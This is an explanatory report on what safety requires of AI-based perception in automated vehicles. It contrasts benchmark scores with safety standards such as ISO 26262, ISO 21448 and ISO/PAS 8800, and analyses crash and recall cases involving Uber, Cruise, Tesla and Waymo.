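# Safety requirements for AI-based perception in automated vehicles, and how they differ from the goals of computer vision research

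## How a car's perception works and what safety means for it

An automated vehicle needs a description of the free road, other vehicles, pedestrians and their movements, signs and lights before it can steer or brake. A perception model produces this description from camera, lidar or radar data. The model is learned, which means that engineers ran an algorithm that adjusted its internal numbers, often many millions of them, until its outputs matched a large set of examples, instead of writing rules for recognising a pedestrian. If the description is wrong, the car can hit someone, so manufacturers and regulators have to state what the model must be able to do and then judge whether it can. Computer vision, the research field these models come from, judges them by their scores on shared collections of images, but a model can score well and still be unfit for use in a car.

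### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

When a pedestrian steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car's sensors register her in different ways. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a post by the American robotaxi operator Waymo, describes what each type of sensor contributes. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses to capture the three-dimensional shape of the scene. Cameras capture colour and lettering, such as those of traffic lights and street signs. Radar measures speed and keeps working in heavy rain, fog or dust. Not every manufacturer fits all three.

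Traditional designs then pass the data through a sequence of stages, which *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) lists as perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception usually begins with detection, which outputs a box round each object in the image, with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence between 0 and 1. Segmentation instead assigns a class to every pixel or lidar point, which suits things that do not fit in a box, such as free road. 3D detection gives each box a position in space, measured in metres, as well as a size and a heading.

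Detection produces a new list of boxes many times a second, each list describing a single instant. Tracking links an object's boxes across successive lists into a track and uses it to compute the object's speed and direction. Prediction turns that track into likely paths for the next few seconds, such as a pedestrian crossing, stopping or stepping back. Planning picks a path and speed that keep the car clear of those paths, and control converts the plan into brake pressure and steering angle.

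All this has to happen quickly. At 50 km/h a car covers almost 14 metres in a second, and hard braking on a dry road, at say 7 metres per second squared, takes about another 14 metres. If the pedestrian enters the list at 40 metres, the chain has nearly two seconds to start braking, but at 20 metres it has less than half a second. A detector may therefore find her too late for the car to stop in time.

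Errors can enter at any stage. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) gives an example in which the perception module correctly detects and tracks a pedestrian, but the system fails to predict that the pedestrian will cross, and the human driver has to take over. A miss, in which an object that is there does not appear in the list, is usually harder to repair than a bad prediction because it leaves the later stages nothing to work on. A missed pedestrian has no track or predicted path, so the planner treats the pedestrian's place as free road. A tracker can carry an object it already holds through a few frames without a detection, and the lidar may register what the camera image does not show, but neither helps with a pedestrian who never entered the list through any sensor. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software,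 told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that "if you just can't see it, the AI can't do much". The opposite error, a false detection, puts an object on the list where there is none and can make the car brake hard in front of following traffic for no reason.

### Training, held-out tests and the research goal

To train a detector, developers collect recordings, and people (or other models) mark the objects in them. The network learns to estimate the conditional probability that the correct output is y given the sensor data x, which *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) writes as p(Y = y | X = x). The developers set aside part of the recordings beforehand. Because this part is excluded from training, a good score on it is evidence that the network has learned something general and not merely memorised its examples.

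The held-out recordings usually come from the same source as the training recordings, with the same cities, the same cameras and often the same few months. A good score is therefore evidence that the model will do well on more data of that kind, but little evidence of how it will do in snow if nobody recorded in snow.

Researchers compare models on shared data sets. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) describes KITTI, one of the most popular data sets for 3D detection, whose public benchmark ranks detectors by average precision. The common summary figure is mean average precision (mAP), which averages over confidence thresholds and object classes. Researchers usually aim to score higher than the last published model. This goal is useful because anyone with the data can reproduce the score and see which method works better.

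An average can hide the cases that safety depends on. In an invented test set of 10,000 pedestrians, 100 stand against a low sun. Model A finds 9,610 of the other 9,900 and 90 of the 100 against the sun, for a total of 9,700. Model B finds 9,730 and 20, for a total of 9,750, so it ranks higher by pedestrians found. But B is a much worse choice for a car that drives west every evening, and its misses will cluster at the same hour and on the same roads.

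### What "safe" means

The car industry defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, according to Koopman and Widen's *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). Risk here combines the probability of harm with its severity, and it is unreasonable if society's moral standards make it unacceptable in the context. The first global UN rules for automated driving, adopted in June 2026, also require manufacturers to demonstrate that their system poses no unreasonable risk, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The system must also drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

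This goal always applies to a particular operational design domain (ODD), which consists of the roads, speeds, weather and light for which the developers designed the system. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, also mentions geography, time of day and particular traffic or road features. If the ODD includes evening driving, it also includes low sun, and good performance at noon does not make up for poor performance at dusk if a pedestrian is struck every few weeks as a result. Safety also depends on how severe the consequences of an error are, whereas a typical benchmark counts a missed pedestrian on the far pavement the same as one in the car's path.

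The safety goal is also much vaguer than the research goal. Nobody can compute from a test set whether a risk is unreasonable, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Koopman and Widen argue that even a lower total risk than human drivers pose would not settle this, partly because a fair human baseline is hard to establish, and partly because a lower total can still mean more risk for particular people or in particular situations.

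### Why nobody can check a detector against its specification

For ordinary safety-critical software, engineers write down what a component must do, refine this into a design and then into code, and check each step against the one before. ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, assumes that engineers can completely specify what the component must do. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) question this assumption for pedestrian recognition. They argue that people learn categories such as "pedestrian" partly from examples, and that rules capture them only in part.

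A dictionary definition of "pedestrian" does not help much. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) considers Merriam-Webster's, "a person going on foot", and concludes that an unambiguous definition remains an open issue. Merriam-Webster's wording excludes a wheelchair user, a worker kneeling at a manhole and someone who has fallen in the road. "Person" is closer to the intent, but it also includes the passengers behind the windows of a bus.

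Salay and Czarnecki think the training set cannot serve as the specification. A specification covers every possible input, including those nobody has recorded, whereas a training set is a finite list. It may contain few of the dangerous cases because these are rare, the model may learn accidental details of it, and the streets may change after the recording.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) points out that engineers can state a high-level requirement such as "identify pedestrians" and trace it to the harm it should prevent. They can also write partial specifications. For example, if no pedestrian is taller than nine feet, a rule can discard any taller "pedestrian" the system detects. The system can also flag disagreements between two recognisers trained on different data. These measures are useful, but the height rule does nothing about missed pedestrians, and two recognisers can miss the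 same person.

Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how many of the conventional methods recommended by ISO 26262 still apply when software lacks a specification or an implementation that a person can read. They weighted each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. If only the specification is missing, about half of the methods still apply, both for testing (running the software) and for verification (checking it by inspection or analysis). If only the implementation is unreadable, 97% of the testing methods still apply, but only 26% of the verification methods do. Neural networks for perception tend to lack both a specification and a readable implementation. The estimate dates from 2018 and covers one standard, so the percentages are best read as a rough indication of how many methods are lost.

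### Faults, insufficiencies and triggering conditions

A hazard is a behaviour of the vehicle that can lead to harm, such as not braking for a pedestrian. Sometimes the cause is a fault, like a loose camera cable or a programming mistake. Safety engineers have long experience with faults.

With perception models, the cause is often a functional insufficiency, a limit in specification or performance that can cause a hazard although nothing is broken. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives examples of both. If the specification of a motorway function leaves out uncommon road signs, the function cannot process them properly, even if the programmers implemented the specification faithfully. A front radar's limited range is a performance limit. Such limits can exist for a long time without causing an error. A triggering condition is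 the circumstance that makes one cause a hazardous error. In the example of model B, this is the low sun. The pedestrian does not appear in the list, even though the camera works and the code runs as written.

*The Safety Shell* (2023) discusses supervised test drives in which 14% of disengagements (moments when automated driving ended and a human took over) were due to faults and 69% to functional insufficiencies. A manufacturer who looked only for broken parts would therefore have missed most of the problems in those drives. However, the data are old, and a disengagement is not a crash.

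### Who is driving

How much a missed detection matters depends on whether a human is supervising the system. An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task within set limits, without human supervision. A driver assistance system steers or brakes, but a human must supervise it. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, uses the same division in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. An ADS covers Levels 3 to 5 of the scale published by the engineering association SAE, while at Level 2 the car controls speed and steering and the driver must remain fully engaged throughout. Automatic emergency braking also depends on perception, but *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* explains that the scale excludes it because it intervenes only for a moment.

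A supervising driver is an imperfect safeguard. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) consider a hypothetical Level 2 function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The car is on a similar road beside the motorway, but the perception system places it on the motorway, so the car offers hands-off driving and the driver accepts. Under the conventional analysis of faults, no safety measure was needed because the driver is responsible for activating the function in the right place. When they analysed insufficiencies, they found that a collision with severe injuries was possible and concluded that the risk needed further assessment.

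An ADS lacks even this safeguard. Koopman and Widen add that the system must then enforce the limits of its ODD itself, by refusing trips outside them and responding safely when fog or a closed road takes it outside them mid-trip. So the perception model has to supply evidence about the conditions as well as about the pedestrian.

### Modular designs and end-to-end models

The chain from detection to braking describes a modular design. Engineers can inspect each stage's output, which helps safety assessors. The drawback, according to *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026), is that errors propagate from stage to stage and nobody optimises the whole system. An end-to-end model is trained to go from sensor data to a driving path without separately specified perception. The survey reports that training goals are shifting accordingly, from accurate perception to consistency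 with planning and safety. This moves research somewhat closer to safety requirements, because training now penalises a missed object more when the miss changes the path. But end-to-end training can also remove the list of objects that an assessor would have checked for misses.

*Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes models that go straight from images to actions as opaque and sensitive to changes in their input. Vision-language-action models (VLAs), one response to these problems, take images and text and output actions, often with reasons in words. Some designs pair a slow model for deliberation with a fast planner for critical moments.

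Companies disagree about how far to take end-to-end learning. Axios reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building end-to-end systems, whereas Thirumalai says that pure end-to-end systems did not meet Waymo's safety bar. Waymo has an interest in defending its head start, and Axios notes that its experience does not settle the debate. The approaches are also more similar than the companies' marketing suggests. Waymo has replaced many specialised modules with a few large models, and its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design that is trained end to end but still outputs objects and road features, and a separate layer that checks each proposed path. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* cites EMMA, a Waymo research model that produces paths, objects and road elements directly from camera data.

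The system's outputs determine what a safety requirement can specify. If the system produces a list of objects, the requirement can be that every pedestrian within a certain distance appears in it. A pure end-to-end model produces no such list, so the requirement has to apply to the path or the braking, and it is harder to find out why the car failed to brake.

### Three demands on a perception model

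Organisers of a workshop at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), one of the field's leading conferences, ask for three properties in particular. Explainability is how well a person can find out why a model gave an output, such as why the pedestrian against the sun was missing from the list. Robustness means still performing as required when weather, sensor faults or an attacker disturb the input. Domain generalisation means performing well in places or conditions that the training data did not cover.

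The last two overlap. Fog is a disturbance if the model's training data included some fog, but a new domain if the model was trained only in clear weather. To test either property, an engineer has to know what the training data contained.

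## What perception errors have done on the road

When an automated car hits someone or drives into a closed road, investigators have often found that it did detect the hazard, although people tend to assume it did not. In several of the best-documented cases, the sensors registered the person or obstacle in good time, and the mistake happened at a later stage.

One way to separate perception errors from decision errors is to ask whether the car would have behaved properly if the perception model had given the planner a correct description of the surroundings. If so, perception was at fault. If the car would have made the same mistake anyway, the decision was at fault, and a better detector would not have helped. Prediction errors fall between the two.

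Outsiders can rarely apply this test with confidence, because the companies hold the recordings. US recall reports carry NHTSA's letterhead, but the manufacturer supplies their content. A company's statement in such a report that its car detected the hazard is useful evidence, but it comes from an interested party.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with an automated driving system (ADS) that Uber was still developing and a human operator in the driver's seat. The road was dry and had street lighting, according to the case page of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB published its final report as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental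 Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

According to the NTSB findings reported in Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Uber in Crash Wasn't Designed to See Jaywalkers*, the radar first detected Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before impact. At 43 mph (69 km/h), the car was then more than 100 metres away, about four times the distance it needed for a hard stop. The software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next few seconds the lidar detected her repeatedly, and the classification changed between vehicle, bicycle and "other". *Blind Spot*, an article on the crash, reports that the software restarted its tracking each time the classification changed. Without a continuous track, it never determined that she was walking into the car's path.

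About 1.5 seconds before impact, she was partly in the car's lane, and the system treated her as a stationary object and planned to steer round her. Moments later it classed her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped that plan. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. Hard braking at that point could have cut the impact speed to roughly 15 mph, if the brakes had responded at once. But Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to reduce erratic behaviour, and the car hit her at 39 mph. Those last details come from the NTSB's preliminary report, which gives slightly different timings and is summarised in Streetsblog USA's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018). The operator was looking down until an alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

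Perception was at fault, although the sensors had registered the pedestrian in time. Errors in classification and tracking caused prediction to fail. The specification also had a gap, because Uber's design made no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Smart Cities Dive lists "pedestrian" among the labels the system tried, but the NTSB found that the system never classified her as one. A benchmark that scores each image separately would have detected the wrong labels but not the lost track, which arguably did more harm.

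### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but also hit her, and came to a stop. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. In the recall that followed, Cruise told NHTSA that its software had wrongly classed the collision as a side impact. The car was designed to pull over after a side impact, but it should have stayed where it was after hitting a person.

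The robotaxi had little time to avoid the first impact, and faster perception might not have prevented it. The dragging is a clearer failure of perception, because the decision to pull over was correct given the system's description of the surroundings, but that description left out a woman under the car. Developers usually think of perception as detecting things ahead that the car might hit, and a test set of road scenes is unlikely to include a person underneath the vehicle.

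### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver assistance system, so a driver must supervise it and can compensate for a perception failure only if they notice it in time. NHTSA (2026) therefore opened an engineering analysis (EA26002) of whether FSD detects that poor visibility has degraded its performance and alerts the driver early enough to respond. An engineering analysis is the second and more thorough stage of a US defect investigation and can lead to a recall.

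NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes what the agency had learned by March. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone, and it added software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded. NHTSA counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

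Perception failed twice over in those crashes. The system missed a vehicle, and it also missed the fact that its cameras could no longer be relied on. With driver assistance the failure to warn is at least as serious as the failure to detect, since a driver who can see through the glare may still brake if he knows that the car will not. (Methods for noticing degraded sensors come up later.)

Tesla began work on an update to the degradation software on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspects that the count is too low for some periods, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from identifying crashes uniformly.

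In July NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several amount to an outline of a perception requirement for poor visibility. The agency asks for the maximum distances at which FSD detects an object and at which it classifies one, in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It asks how long the system takes to recognise that its view is obscured, and how long it takes to alert the driver. It also asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the training, validation and test data, and how often the software that detects degraded visibility was right and wrong.

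NHTSA also asks how Tesla's changes to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility affected the rate of missed detections. Any developer faces this trade-off, because drivers complain about a car that brakes for no reason, while a missed vehicle may go unnoticed for months. The agency also asks why a 2024 change turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

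The letter quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, who wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". With an ODD that wide, Tesla would need safety evidence that covers fog and low sun.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. The investigation was still open in October, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reported that it covered 3,203,754 vehicles. No resulting recall has become public. FOX 29's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* reports that NHTSA is also checking whether six more crashes are related.

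The role of perception is less clear in other Tesla crashes. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure marked with cones and flares in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but Digital Trends notes that investigators had not confirmed this. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three further deaths in federal records, but the records are so heavily redacted that outsiders cannot tell whether perception played a part.

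### Waymo cars that detected the hazard

Waymo's robotaxis drive without a supervisor, and the company's recalls cover several parts of the driving system. According to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026), earlier recalls concerned how the cars predicted the movement of a towed vehicle and how they responded to poles.

The school bus recall is the clearest example of a decision error. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars detected school buses with flashing red lights and stopped or slowed for them, but drove on before the lights went off. Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has a feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes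 computed that the car was in the bus's way and made it drive on to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025.

This explanation may be incomplete. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after the fix. In Austin, Texas, where the school district documented 19 violations, one car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the agency also wants to identify what caused the later incidents. They may have a different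 cause, possibly in perception.

The recall over flooded roads followed a single event on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected "potentially untraversable" water, slowed down and drove on. On this account the error was the decision to continue, but that decision was based on an uncertain description of the water, because a camera or a lidar registers the water's surface and not its depth. A requirement could address either the uncertainty or the decision.

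Waymo's interim remedy narrowed the operational design domain of all 3,791 vehicles, using weather restrictions and map changes to keep them away from fast roads when flooding is likely. Narrowing the domain is often the quickest fix, since a company can do it the same day, as Waymo did. But Waymo's remedy depends on forecasting where the water will be.

The Santa Monica case involves occlusion, a limit that no detector can remove. On 23 January 2026, a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school during drop-off, and a Waymo hit the child. Waymo reported minor injuries. According to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*, the company also says its car detected the child immediately and braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. NHTSA's opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), neither confirms nor disputes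 this. The agency is asking whether the car showed appropriate caution, given the school, the time of day and the other children nearby.

If Waymo's account is right, the car responded well once the child was visible. That leaves open whether 17 mph was too fast beside a parked SUV that could hide a child. A careful human driver slows down there even without seeing anyone. For a car to do the same, the perception model has to report which areas are hidden from the sensors, as well as which objects it detects, and the planner has to allow for a child coming out of those hidden areas.

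### Waymo in closed lanes and at police signals

In construction zones, perception errors can be hard to separate from decision errors. NHTSA's amended *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes Waymo's June 2026 recall, which covered 3,871 vehicles and 13 entries into freeway construction zones. According to Waymo, the cars in six cases in Phoenix in April "did not recognize" ramp closure signs and drove past them, which is a perception error. In the other seven cases, all on 18 May in the San Francisco Bay Area, the cars drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo says these cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

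That "and/or" makes the report much less useful to anyone writing a requirement, because it leaves unclear whether the detector missed the cones or the planner steered between detected cones to avoid something else. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade recalled construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and said that the car sped up. His account fits both explanations. Waymo addressed both with new software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight against other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. All driverless vehicles had the software by 29 June.

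The previous recall did not end the problem. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which covers the next recall (26E086), reports that Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that one Waymo also tried to pass a rolling roadblock, in which police cars drive slowly ahead of traffic to hold it back. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways throughout the United States.

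*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026) places the recalls after that ban. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo told reporters that the closed-lane events arose from unusual circumstances and caused no collisions or injuries, and that there was no remedy yet. The press accounts of recall 26E086 give no technical cause, so it is unclear whether the cars failed to recognise the closures or recognised them and drove on.

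Waymo filed a separate recall, 26E087, over intersections where police direct traffic by hand. Each recall covers 4,488 vehicles, which *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes as the whole driverless fleet. AutoSpies describes the crash that led to 26E087, on 8 May 2026. A Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to. Cross traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall.

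The car had detected the officer and obeyed the signal but, as with Herzberg in Tempe, the system then lost the information it needed. If its description of the scene had still included an officer with a raised hand behind the passing cars, the Waymo would presumably have stayed where it was. Even a detector that scored perfectly on every image from that intersection would not have prevented the crash, because the passing cars briefly hid the officer.

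### The cases side by side

The requirements in the right-hand column are reconstructions from the cases, and no regulator wrote them. Most would need numerical values before anyone could test them. Only some concern detecting an object, which is what detection benchmarks measure.

| Case | Error | Triggering condition | Requirement that would have covered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Perception: changing classes and lost tracks; also a gap in the specification and disabled emergency braking | A pedestrian with a bicycle crossing away from a crosswalk | Keep an object's track when its class changes, and brake for anything moving into the path, whatever its class |
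| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Perception: wrong type of collision, person under the car not recognised | A person thrown into the car's path by another vehicle | After any collision that may involve a person, stay still until someone has established where that person is |
| Tesla FSD, nine crashes (driver assistance) | Perception: degraded view not recognised, warning late or absent; vehicles ahead missed in further crashes | Glare, fog, airborne dust | Recognise when detection range falls below a set distance, and alert the driver a set time before he must act |
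| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | Decision, after a wrong prediction (Waymo's account; NHTSA is examining later incidents) | A stopped school bus that the software computed it was blocking | Stay stopped until the lights are off and the stop arm is in, whatever other priorities apply |
| Waymo, flooded road, April 2026 | Decision, on an uncertain description | Water of unknown depth on a 40 mph road | Stop before standing water unless the system can establish that it is shallow enough |
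| Waymo, Santa Monica, January 2026 | None in detection, by Waymo's account; NHTSA is examining the car's caution | A child hidden by a double-parked SUV near a school | Report hidden areas, and choose a speed that allows for a child running out of them |
| Waymo, construction zones, April and May 2026 | Perception in Phoenix; perception, decision or both in the Bay Area | Ramp closure signs; cones along a closed lane | Recognise signs and cones that mark a closure from a set distance, and never trade a closure against a lesser hazard |
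| Waymo, closed lanes, October and November 2026 | Not public | Closed freeway lanes | The same as for construction zones, with a test that each software update still meets it |
| Waymo, police hand signals, May 2026 | Perception over time: officer lost from view, instruction not retained | Cross traffic hiding the officer | Keep an officer's instruction in force until the officer changes it or has clearly left |

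## What the standards and the law ask of perception

The main safety standards mostly describe how to derive requirements for perception. They do not specify, for example, how far away a car must recognise a traffic cone. The standards are voluntary, but manufacturers often write them into contracts with suppliers. The law mostly requires an argument that the finished vehicle is safe.

### Faults and insufficiencies: ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

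Developers usually encounter ISO 26262, the standard for faults, first. It starts from a list of hazards. The team rates each one for the severity of the possible injuries (S0 to S3), the probability of being in a situation where the hazard matters (E1 to E4) and the difficulty of avoiding the harm (C0 to C3). In the table that Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce, the sum of the three ratings determines the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), as long as none is zero. A total of 10 gives D, the strictest level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A hazard with a lower total is labelled QM, for quality management, and counts as not safety-critical.

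A robotaxi's failure to brake for a pedestrian would probably be rated S3 for severity, E4 for exposure and C3 for controllability, which makes it ASIL D, the strictest level. If a driver could easily step in (C1), the same failure would be only ASIL B. The level determines how rigorously the engineers have to work. ISO 26262 offers numerical targets for random hardware failures, such as fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours at ASIL D. It has no such target for how often a working detector may miss a pedestrian.

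ISO 21448 covers those misses because it deals with functional insufficiencies. The team searches for triggering conditions and sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. For known hazardous scenarios, the team improves the design or narrows the ODD. For unknown ones, it keeps searching, because it has to find a weakness, such as one in low sun, before it can fix it.

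In this analysis, if a hazard can injure someone and is not generally controllable, the team has to compare the remaining risk with an acceptance criterion, even when the hazard is too rare to receive an ASIL. This applied to the hands-off motorway function described earlier, despite its QM label. Abbaspour and colleagues name several principles for setting the criterion, including "positive risk balance" (the safety benefits must outweigh the new risks) and "as low as reasonably practicable". ISO 21448 does not prescribe a figure. The developer chooses a principle, turns it into a criterion for the vehicle and breaks this down into measurable targets for classes of scenario, such as pedestrians crossing at night.

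*AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) lists an annex of ISO 21448 on the implications for machine learning. Developers need a newer document to learn how to specify, train and test a model.

### ISO/PAS 8800: the learned model

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in series-production vehicles. It is a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), which ISO can publish with less consensus than a full international standard needs. ISO already lists it as due for revision. The Serbian standards institute records that a preliminary project numbered 8800-2 ended in March 2026 without a result.

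According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), the first step is to decide where ISO 26262 still applies and where the developer must switch to ISO/PAS 8800. In a pedestrian detector, for example, the processor and the ordinary code around the network stay under ISO 26262, while the trained model comes under ISO/PAS 8800.

The safety lifecycle begins when the vehicle-level team hands over safety requirements, because hazard analysis is outside the document's scope. The developers refine these into requirements for the model, choose a type of model and justify the choice, specify and collect data, train and test the model, and analyse the remaining errors. They return to earlier steps as they learn more, often several times. Meanwhile, they build an assurance argument, which explains why the model is safe enough and presents the evidence. After release, they collect data from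 the road, periodically re-evaluate the argument and decide whether a retrained model needs new approval.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists many of the standard's "shall" requirements, which a developer must meet to claim conformity. Every requirement on the model must trace back to a vehicle-level requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of a functional insufficiency. Every test case for a component needs a pass/fail criterion. Developers must also examine how the computer on which they built the model differs from the one in the car. A network compressed to fit the car's chip, for example, may miss pedestrians that the original detected.

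The data requirements differ most from research practice. Researchers usually take a shared data set as given and compete to do well on it. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the data set has its own requirements, which must be traceable to the model's safety requirements. Developers must analyse how gaps in the data could lead the model to violate a safety requirement, find the root causes, and specify how to prevent or mitigate them. For example, if nobody recorded pedestrians at dusk, this analysis should reveal the gap before training, and the developers might then spend a month recording in the evenings. They must also maintain the data set after release, when the fleet encounters things missing from the recordings.

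ISO/PAS 8800 also requires developers to identify where the model does not fully meet its safety requirements, or meets them only in part of the input space (the whole range of inputs for which it must work), and to report this to the team responsible for the surrounding system. Model B from the invented example earlier, which missed most pedestrians against a low sun, would fall under this duty. The vehicle team could then add a lidar, lower the speed at dusk or exclude low sun from the ODD. Researchers publishing a benchmark score have no such duty and can report model B's higher total without mentioning the sun. ISO/PAS 8800 requires the report only within the development organisation, not to a regulator or the public.

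In ISO/PAS 8800, robustness, generalisation and explainability are "safety-related properties" of AI systems. An informative annex discusses them in detail but creates no obligations. According to the engineering software company Ansys, developers consider each property when deriving requirements and decide whether it applies to their model. A property therefore becomes binding only after the developer writes it into a requirement. For more detail on robustness, ISO refers readers to a general technical report on neural networks, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) also lists its companion, ISO/IEC 24029-2, which covers formal methods that use mathematical proof instead of sampling.

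ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the developer to decide how many pedestrians a detector may miss, at what distance and in what weather. Its informative annexes give guidance on choosing metrics and designing thresholds, and list typical performance metrics for machine learning. ISO explains that detailed requirements are not possible because applications vary widely and the state of the art is changing rapidly. The document concentrates on machine learning but does not go into the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, the type of model used for most perception.

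### ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600: the whole system

A car can be unsafe even if its detector meets all its requirements. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of a complete automated driving system (ADS). Its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to such systems, so the same properties appear there too.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard lists topics the argument has to address, including perception and machine learning, and leaves the developer to make the case on each. It does not require a particular technology or set a pass mark for road tests.

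### The law in late 2026

The UN rules that UN News reported as approved in June 2026 consist of two texts. One is a UN regulation for countries in which an authority approves each vehicle type before sale. The other is for the parties to a different treaty, including the United States, and takes effect in a country only through national law. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) identifies this second text as Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26.

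The UN regulation is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) calls it a draft, provisionally numbered 185. It will become law, probably around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation.

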